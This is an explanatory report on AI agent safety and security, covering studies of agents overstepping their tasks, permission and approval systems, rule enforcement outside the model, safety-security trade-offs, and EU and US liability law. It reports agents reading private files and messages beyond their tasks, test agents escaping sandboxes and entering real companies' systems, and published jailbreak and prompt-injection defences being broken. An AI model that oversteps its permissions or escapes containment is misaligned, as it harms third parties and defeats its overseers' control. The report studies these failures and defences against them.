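Checking whether an agent finished its task doesn't reveal whether it overstepped. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, almost the same rate as overall. More reasoning effort made practically no difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Extra effort sometimes gave an agent more opportunity to look beyond what its task required. When asked to find a sales target, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

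Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under malicious instructions. In 87 matched pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of the pressure, the rates were 23.5% and 17.6%. Ordinary pressures included a vague request, an old instruction that no longer applied, and a proper procedure that took more steps than an improper shortcut. The PocketOS agent faced similar pressure when its credentials failed.

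This result is strong evidence that testing agents only against attackers will miss many failures. It doesn't show that attackers are less dangerous, because the malicious instructions were fixed in advance, while real attackers adapt theirs.

### Asking first

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area. But consulting the user may not be the cause, because tasks in which an agent notices that it should ask may also be easier to get right. Real users are less reliable than the one in these tests, which was another language model that the researchers had told exactly what to refuse.

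Agents also stop to ask the user less often when carrying out tasks than their answers to test questions suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. A second test gave the models 48 of these scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often in the second test, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

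Unlike the first test, the second didn't show the model the proposed action or mention permission, so the reason for the drop is unclear. Still, if a company asks a model whether it would seek permission, the answer may suggest much more caution than the agent later shows.

Even when an agent asks for permission, people often approve actions outside the original request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 11 necessary actions and 7 that went beyond the instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

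Each participant used one of three systems. Some approved or denied every action. Others had a model review each action first and send them only the doubtful ones. The rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
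|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions people approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

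The rules were weak mainly because people had postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

In automated review, the model correctly sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but they approved nearly half of them. Refusing everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

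A participant who approves an action may want it. Under standing rules, all 31 people who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Whether this is a failure is debatable, since approval extends what the user has authorised. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 people let the agent read private messages it didn't need. No real money or personal data was at stake, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts.

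The study also can't show why people with standing rules approved more. They saw requests only in categories they had set to "ask", so people who chose "never" for a category made no further decisions about it. But given the result, it is risky to assume that a rule protects users just because they wrote it.

### Rules outside the model

A database's permission check applies no matter what an agent says. If a separate program refuses every request to delete a production volume, it will block the deletion even if the model forgets its instructions. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested how many rules for agents could be enforced this way.

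They examined rules for an airline assistant, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks. For example, before cancelling a ticket, the software can compare the customer's identity with the ticket holder's:

allow cancellation only if customer ID = ticket holder's ID

The check needs a reliable source for the customer's identity. In the researchers' version, the model supplies the ID, so an attacker might get it to enter the ticket holder's. Taking the identity from the customer's login would prevent this.

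Without such checks, agents broke the enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs, even though all the rules were in their instructions. The rate depended on the model, the setting and whether the simulated user was trying to provoke a violation. With the checks, the rate was zero by design, because the test counted only violations that the software could detect and block.

The effect on usefulness is more informative. The share of tasks that agents completed didn't fall in any of the comparisons:

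| Assistant and model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The differences for the airline assistant could be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent benefits from learning why an action failed. If the software blocks a ticket cancellation and returns the reason (the passenger has already flown), the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

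The checks stop mistakes and manipulation in the same way. Without checks, the medical assistant broke a rule in 23% of runs on ordinary tasks and in 62% of runs when simulated users tried to make it do so. The checks brought both figures to zero. In the researchers' example, refunds above $50 need approval, and the software enforces this rule whether a confused agent or a fraudster is behind the request.

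In DelegationBench, three models scored between 97.3% and 100% when Pochampally gave them explicit rules about when to act and when to ask. But most of those tests involved a single short decision, whereas the agents in Hong and colleagues' study had to apply many rules over a whole conversation. The two studies also tested different models. Clear rules help, but an agent that follows a rule in a short test may still break it during a long task, so these results don't show that such checks are unnecessary.

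McCann gives a theoretical reason for checking an agent's individual requests instead of trying to predict everything it will do. A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour will comply with a given rule. But a program can easily check whether a particular request would delete a volume.

Permitted requests can combine into a forbidden result. In McCann's example, an agent looks up sensitive data, puts it into a web address and opens that address in a browser, which sends the data to an outsider. A filter that checks only outgoing email wouldn't block this. Information flow control could stop the leak only if it also checked what the browser sends.

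### When the task itself is vague

To apply least privilege, someone has to list what a task needs. This is easy for "cancel this booking" but much harder for "sort out my inbox before the holidays", because neither the user nor the agent knows in advance which messages to answer, move or delete.

A task may require broad access. An agent that must delete old newsletters needs permission to delete mail, which also lets it delete a contract. The user has authorised only the first, but a permission system can't separate the two unless someone defines "old newsletter" in terms that software can check, such as the sender, the date and the presence of an unsubscribe link.

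Some rules for narrow assistants have the same problem. The airline's policy barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. It is unclear whether a customer who writes "this delay ruined my trip, what are you going to do about it?" is asking. Hong and colleagues point out that software could enforce a rule that requires the exact word "compensation". That rule would deny help to customers who phrase their request differently.

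Using another language model to interpret the rules brings back some of the uncertainty. Yan built a program that uses a model to assign each tool to a permission category based on its description. In a test with "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The program also classified each tool as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones.

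People don't always agree on what an instruction authorises, either. Pochampally's scenarios included pairs with the same proposed action but a narrower request in one version. For example, the proposed action might be to move a meeting when the user had either said "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or only asked the agent to review the calendar for conflicts. Every model was much less willing to act when the request was narrower. But 52.8% of votes from the three people who labelled the scenarios still favoured acting, compared with 80.6% when the user had requested the action. All three were computer science students, so other users might judge differently, but an agent can't satisfy everyone with one fixed interpretation.

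Reversible actions help with vague tasks because they make a wrong guess less harmful. An agent told to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder could move them to the trash, where the user can recover them for 30 days, instead of deleting them permanently. Software can enforce this without knowing which files matter. Yan also suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action, or a chance to undo it afterwards. But nobody can make a recipient forget a message, so an agent with a vague task should prepare drafts and leave the sending to a person.

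## Can work on safety weaken security, or the reverse?

The back door of a shop has to let staff out in a fire and keep thieves from getting in. If the owner fits an electric lock that releases when the power fails, the staff can always get out, but a thief can get in by cutting the power. A lock that stays shut without power stops the thief but may trap the staff. Many buildings avoid this choice by fitting a push bar on the inside that always opens the door, which stays locked from the outside. This works because people escaping and people breaking in are on opposite sides of the door.

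Safety and security can conflict in aircraft design. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to resist forced entry. Crew outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots fell unconscious, but someone inside could block the code for several minutes to keep out a hijacker who had learned it. On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

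### Stopping on demand and emergency access

Designers often make a machine stop when it is unsure, because doing nothing is usually safer than doing the wrong thing. An attacker can then stop the machine by making it unsure. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In December 2025 a blackout there put out traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do. Nobody had attacked the cars, but a saboteur could have blocked the same streets by cutting the power.

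The recruitment assistant would have this weakness if it stopped all screening whenever it found hidden instructions in a résumé, because one applicant could then delay everyone. If it sets the suspicious file aside and keeps screening the others, attackers delay only their own applications.

Emergency channels can also give attackers a way in. Zhao (2026) gives the examples of remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and wireless update links in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on the single Chinese word for both safety and security. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose safety case rests on the claim that every identified hazard has a remedy. That claim would no longer hold if an attacker got past the check on software updates and changed how the car's sensors interpret the road. An AI company opens a similar channel if its support engineers can switch off a filter to fix an urgent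 fault.

### Adversarial training and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training, which trains a model on the most damaging inputs the developer can find, can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Lin and colleagues note that it can also make the model less fair.

To see why, suppose a model tells cats from dogs by two clues. The animal's shape gives the right answer 95% of the time, and nobody can alter it. The picture's fine texture always gives the right answer unless an attacker reverses it. In ordinary use, the clues disagree in 5% of pictures and texture is right in all of them, so a model with 99% accuracy can follow shape in at most a fifth of those pictures.

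Now an attacker reverses the texture in every picture. The clues disagree in 95% of pictures, and shape is right each time. The model can't distinguish these pictures from ordinary disagreements, so it still follows shape at most a fifth of the time:

accuracy under attack ≤ 1/5 × 95% = 19%

A model that uses only shape scores 95% with or without the attacker. Using only shape lowers ordinary accuracy by four percentage points but raises accuracy under attack by at least 76. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2019.

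In early measurements, adversarial training caused a larger loss of accuracy on normal inputs. In 2018 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues tested models on small photos of ten kinds of object. An ordinary model got 95.2% of normal photos right, but only 3.5% once an attacker had made tiny changes to them. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the altered photos to 45.8% but lowered it on normal photos to 87.3%.

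The loss was also uneven. In 2021 Han Xu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model recognised 93% of cars but only 65% of cats in normal photos, although its training data contained equal numbers of each. Under attack, it recognised 67% of cars and 17% of cats. A face recognition system with the same pattern would fail some people far more often than others.

Developers have since found ways to defend image models against attacks with less loss of accuracy on normal photos. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 93.7% accuracy on normal photos and 73.7% under attack, using far more computation and artificial training images. The best ordinary models still exceed 99% on normal photos. Developers of language models can also put much of the defence in a separate classifier, which doesn't affect the model's own abilities. The drawback is then mistaken refusals, which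 newer classifiers have made rare.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy protects against both data thieves and accidental leaks by adding random noise, and the noise is as large for a small group as for a big one. A standard way to publish a count adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so if ε is 0.1, the published count is off by 10 people on average. That is an error of 0.1% for a group of 10,000 but 50% for a group of 20.

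Training with differential privacy has the same difficulty. The developer caps how far each example can shift the model, then adds noise. Examples from a rare group often need the largest shifts because the model has learned least about them, and there are fewer of them to outweigh the noise. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces by gender. It was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy reduced its accuracy much more for Black faces.

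Later work suggests this is avoidable in some settings. In 2023 Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with models already trained on other images, and applied differential privacy only while adapting them to the sensitive data. Accuracy came within a few percentage points of the best models without privacy protection, and their medical models showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than unprotected models did. But the privacy guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose pictures were used in the initial training.

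VaultGemma had no such head start, since its developers used differential privacy from the beginning. Rare facts, like rare groups, have few examples to outweigh the noise. This may partly explain VaultGemma's low trivia score, though the developers' tests didn't isolate the cause.

### Logs and users' privacy

A developer can't notice that a man is using its system to write three polite messages a day to a former partner unless it keeps a record of his requests. But keeping records also gives a thief more to steal. If a service handles a million conversations a day, a thief who copies its logs gets 30 million conversations if the service keeps them for 30 days, and 730 million if it keeps them for two years.

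In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chats and secret keys. Courts can also make companies keep logs and hand them over. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, because newspapers wanted evidence for a copyright case. That duty ended in September, but in November the court told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

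In December 2024, Anthropic described one way to reduce the conflict. Its system, Clio, uses a language model to summarise conversations without private details, then groups the summaries by topic. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. In a test on invented conversations, Clio identified the true topics with 94% accuracy. That is enough to reveal a new kind of scam, but to ban the scammer, a developer still has to trace the group back to an account.

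Storing ordinary chats for less time than flagged ones is a sensible compromise. It works badly for misuse spread across messages that each look harmless, because nothing flags the early messages before the developer deletes them.

### Published detail

Lin and colleagues give transparency as another source of conflict, since it helps people find faults but may also expose weaknesses to attackers. Suppose a lender's model multiplies each of 100 facts about an applicant by a secret weight and adds the results to a fixed number. An attacker who sees only the scores needs 101 well-chosen applications to work out the whole formula. If the lender explains each decision by listing the weights, as an auditor might want, the attacker needs only one application.

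In a similar case in 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two older commercial OpenAI language models for less than $20. They used the detailed probabilities that OpenAI provided with a model's answers, which researchers also use to study how confident models are. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that made the attack possible, which also gave outside researchers less information about the models.

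Secrecy also has a drawback, because a buyer can't tell a strong defence from one that nobody has attacked properly. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of their inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Publication of the defences helped the researchers break them, but the weaknesses already existed, and customers now know about them.

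Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the whole design except the key. A permission check outside the model can still work under that assumption, unlike a filter that depends on attackers not knowing its wording, because reading the check's code doesn't give anyone permission. It therefore makes sense to publish the design and test results, but withhold the details of a particular weakness until someone has fixed it.

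### Measures that serve both

Least privilege, separate backups and permission checks outside the model help against both accidents and attacks. Lin and colleagues add that some techniques for making models more robust help with both natural and deliberate disturbances.

Most of these measures limit what can happen, so they work even if nobody knows the cause. They have little downside when they remove an ability that no honest task requires. The conflicts over adversarial training, logs and published detail are harder to resolve because the same information is useful to both honest people and attackers. For example, a model can use texture to recognise a cat, and an attacker can manipulate that texture to fool it. Similarly, a log that helps an investigator can also help a thief.

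Even a measure that serves both safety and security can create problems elsewhere. Each backup, for example, is another copy of personal data that the company has to protect and eventually delete.

### When one company's accident is another's break-in

A safety failure in one organisation's system can be a security breach for another. This happened during safety work in 2026, when developers were testing the hacking ability of AI agents and the agents entered real companies' systems. Developers run such tests before release to find out how dangerous a model is.

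Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Google confirmed three incidents of its own from May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Semafor reports that OpenAI's agents broke into at least five companies. Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that British researchers counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in tests that involved real outside systems.

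Nobody had attacked Anthropic or told its models to enter a real company. Anthropic's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the models with access. Anthropic had failed to contain its own system, and the three organisations had their data accessed without authorisation, which is a security breach under the American legal definition whatever the intruder intended. The definition that Lin and colleagues use requires an intentional attack, so under it the incident looks more like a containment failure by Anthropic than a breach of the companies' security.

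OpenAI's case differed because its models found and exploited a flaw to escape their test environment. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models' values. The open connection supports that view. However, one of Anthropic's older models continued after recognising that the target was real, so better containment would not address the whole problem.

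Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models to measure what the models could do without them. It says these safeguards would have blocked the intrusions. A test of dangerous abilities therefore needs stronger containment than ordinary use does.

Stored records made the discovery possible. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, while the two organisations it had reached by the time of its report had noticed nothing. The test systems had no access to customer data, so keeping these logs posed little risk to users' privacy. Publishing them could harm the victims, however, so Anthropic planned to release one lightly edited transcript and held back the others. It was also discussing full access for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. Giving an auditor more access than the public is a reasonable response to the conflict over how much detail to publish.

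### Analysing safety and security together

Other engineering fields have looked for ways to catch such conflicts during design. Some methods, such as STPA-Sec, extend a safety analysis to cover attacks. In another, failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), the analyst lists how each part of a system could fail and how someone could exploit it, then traces the consequences of both.

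Another approach keeps the safety and security teams separate but has them exchange findings at agreed points. Zhao describes one such scheme, the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. Its inventors blame poor coordination partly on differences in working methods, language and professional outlook. Zhao also notes that British government guidance treats a safety case as incomplete if it ignores security. Even nuclear power, which long kept the two fields apart, is moving this way. Qi and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested more cooperation between them.

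Separate teams probably suit AI better, because one needs failure rates from ordinary use and the other needs people trying to break the system. Each should review the other's proposals before anyone builds them. For a hospital's symptom adviser, the discussion might go like this:

| Decision | What the safety team wants | What the security team wants | A possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do when unsure | Stop before giving dangerous advice | Prevent attackers from stopping the service | Pass that patient to a nurse and keep serving the others |
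| Emergency access for engineers | Fast repairs at any hour | No extra way in | Named engineers, a second approval and access that expires |
| Records of conversations | Enough detail to investigate missed emergencies | As little as possible to steal | Short storage, with longer storage for reported cases |
| Software updates | Full tests before release | Immediate repair of known weaknesses | A short test of the most dangerous failures, gradual release and a quick way back |

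Both teams have to stay involved after release because a security update can make a system less safe. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. A new filter against prompt injection could cause less obvious harm if it stopped the symptom adviser from receiving messages in which patients described an overdose. The security team might miss the problem if its tests showed only that fewer attacks succeeded.

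Mirto and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI agent has to cover whole runs, because failures often arise from how the model, its memory, its tools and its users interact. They also call for testing in hostile scenarios and continued monitoring after release. The joint review would therefore need to test the complete adviser, including the nurse who takes over, and repeat the tests when any part changes. It should also cover outside suppliers. According to Sabin, a person familiar with the 2026 incidents said the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Each side could have checked its own part carefully and still left the connection open.

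## Who has to prevent each kind of failure, and who answers for it?

Anthropic and Irregular each ran part of the tests that reached real companies, and the fault lay where the two parts met. Ordinary AI products are divided up in much the same way. The recruitment assistant depends on the developer that trained the model, the company that deploys it, the infrastructure suppliers that host its data and deliver its mail, and the recruiter who uses it. Each controls different things:

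| Concern | Developer | Deployer | Infrastructure supplier | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | How well the model resists injected instructions | What the system reads, and what it can do afterwards | Checks on credentials, separation of customers, repair of flaws | Their own password, but not text hidden in a file |
| Privacy | What the model memorises in training | Which records the assistant can read, who may receive them, how long logs last | Who can read stored data, and whether deletion includes backups | What they type in, and a last look at the recipients |
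| Bias | Training data and tests before release | Choice of model, cutoffs, audits of each position | Very little | Whether to follow a recommendation |
| Reliability | Accuracy, and an honest statement of limits | Whether the task suits the model, and how much time staff have to check it | Uptime, backups, warning of changes | Checks on important answers, given time and knowledge |
| Misuse | Refusals, classifiers, bans on accounts | Identity checks, case numbers, logs | Cutting off a customer, though it rarely sees the purpose | Their own purpose |
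| Excess access | How readily the model oversteps | The permissions it grants | Narrow, short-lived credentials and delayed deletion | Which accounts they connect and what they approve |

Some of these controls depend on others. A deployer can give an agent a narrow credential only if the hosting company offers one, which was part of the dispute over PocketOS. Users have little control over anything except misuse, but they are often the people most directly affected by the harm.

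### Inside an organisation

A large deployer usually splits its share of the work among several teams. The security team looks for ways to attack the system, controls credentials and responds to break-ins. The privacy team records what personal data the company holds and decides when to delete it. Lawyers negotiate with suppliers and decide when the company must notify a regulator. The product team chooses what the assistant is for and measures whether it works. Often neither the lawyers nor the product team is clearly responsible for bias. In a small company, one person may do all of this work.

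A failure can get past all of these teams. When the hiring agent sent a background check to the wrong manager, it used a valid account to write to a colleague, so a security monitor would have found nothing suspicious. The product team would have counted the task as completed. The privacy team could have recognised the breach only if somebody had reported it, and the lawyers couldn't have changed the agent's permissions. A company can reduce this risk by naming one owner for each concern and giving that owner the authority to delay a release. The product team is a weak choice to own bias and reliability if managers judge it by how soon it launches.

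### What vulnerability programmes accept

Many AI companies invite outsiders to report security flaws and pay for the serious ones, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Their published rules draw the line between security and other failures quite sharply:

| Programme | What it pays for | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty, since April 2023 | Flaws in its websites and software, such as access to another customer's data | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and invented facts |
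| OpenAI's safety bounty, since March 2026 | Text from an outsider that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time | Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content |
| Google's AI bounty, since October 2025 | Hijacked actions, theft of private data, theft of a model | Jailbreaks and harmful or false content |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, May 2025 | A single method that gets past its safeguards on many questions about weapons of mass destruction | Most other jailbreaks |

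Reporting a prompt injection that makes Google's home assistant unlock someone's door can earn a bug bounty, but reporting one that makes a chatbot insult the person typing does not. OpenAI originally excluded problems with a model's behaviour from its bounty programme, explaining that they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

Another reason, a practical one, is that no single output can show that a model is biased, whereas an engineer can check in an afternoon whether a message unlocks a door. If a model approves 50% of one group and 47% of another, an outsider would need about 4,400 applications from each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Still, companies can pay for that work. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped its users' photos, and the winner showed that it favored faces that looked younger, slimmer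 and lighter-skinned.

OpenAI and Google ask people to report excluded problems through feedback forms or buttons in the product. These reports reach the developer but rarely lead to a public record or a promise to reply. Someone who has suffered harm should also tell the deployer, and can then go to an authority. In the United States, this could be the EEOC for discrimination at work, the Food and Drug Administration for a faulty medical device, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for deceptive claims. In Europe, data protection authorities handle privacy complaints. But a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved, or which one. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for all kinds of AI flaws. Developers could share these reports when several models have the same problem.

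### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and medical devices. Most of those duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls its most consequential change. The European Union gave two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

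| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans, including one on social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education | December 2, 2027 |
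| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The ban that followed the Grok affair is only days old, and the high-risk rules won't cover employers' recruitment software in Europe for another year. Existing data protection and discrimination law applies in the meantime.

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to evaluate those that arise in normal use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must test the system against thresholds set in advance, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable", though the article doesn't specify to whom. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This limit matches what the provider controls, but the other risks go unaddressed if the deployer ignores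 them.

The rules on data and oversight appear in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the amended text. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and state what they assume the data measure. Stating that assumption might have exposed the flaw in the hospital program that used cost as a substitute for illness. The European Union's amendment also allows deployers, and providers of other AI systems, to process sensitive data such as race when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These companies have one less excuse for not testing, but they still aren't required to test.

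A provider must also design the system so that people can override it, stop it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the law allows an exemption for police work where two checks would be disproportionate, so the rule could fail to cover cases like the arrest of Robert Williams.

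*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions. It separates resilience to errors and faults from resilience to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read this as a division between unintentional and intentional causes. They object that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act includes both under cybersecurity, yet a certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. They place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, but a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is hardly an unauthorised third party, so such a case may fit better under foreseeable misuse.

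*Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, gives deployers their own duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

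A company can also move from one role to the other. If it turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Union's amendment, the original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system, so one sentence in its terms might be enough to avoid this duty.

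Separate rules already apply to the most capable general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that run it. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties concern large-scale harm, so they do little for one applicant who is unfairly rejected.

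### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines but gives injured people no general right to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets some of them claim compensation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A claimant must show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

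EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the directive covers products placed on the market after December 8. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts and five had made no known progress. The firm adds that courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, and can order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. Both rules should help people who can't inspect a model.

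Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for property damage, lost private data and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. If an agent deleted someone's family photos, that person could claim the cost of recovering them, but PocketOS couldn't claim for its database because the directive excludes data used for work. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves, so the applicant with the leaked criminal record would have to rely on data protection law.

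A patient injured after bad advice from a chatbot has a less certain claim. The directive covers AI systems but not "information", such as the content of an e-book, so a developer might argue that its chatbot supplied only information. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes wouldn't be enough to protect the developer from liability, because a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers.

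### What American law requires

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Three states regulate frontier models, the most capable ones, and mainly address severe risks. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the main duties:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
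| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York duties apply to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The critical incidents it covers include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Singhal objects that this definition leaves out whoever prompted, configured or deployed the model.

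An unfair rejection or a leaked medical record falls far below those thresholds, so the victims depend on older laws. Federal discrimination law covers hiring, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing how far it applies to software vendors. Health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers, and some states have general privacy laws. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it imposed a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for security. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent false matches, that these matches led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting, and that they were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations. The case involved both unreliability and bias, and the FTC pursued the deployer even though nobody had attacked the system.

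The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

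Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could cover intrusions like those in the 2026 tests, in which no developer had told a model to enter a real company. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

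### Does an attack break the chain of liability?

Qi and colleagues compare two American companies. The first releases a model with no safeguards, and someone gets hurt when it fails. That company could well be liable. The second follows best practice, but users bypass its safeguards to do harm with the model. A court might then decide that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the injury. The second company can also argue that the industry has no settled way to stop such attacks, which makes it hard to show that the company should have done more.

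The opposing view is that a company has a duty to protect people from attacks it can foresee. American courts have accepted this in other fields. After hackers stole payment details from the Wyndham hotel group three times, the FTC sued the company over its poor security. Wyndham tried to have the case thrown out, but a federal appeals court let it proceed in 2015. The court said a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when someone else's conduct was the more direct cause.

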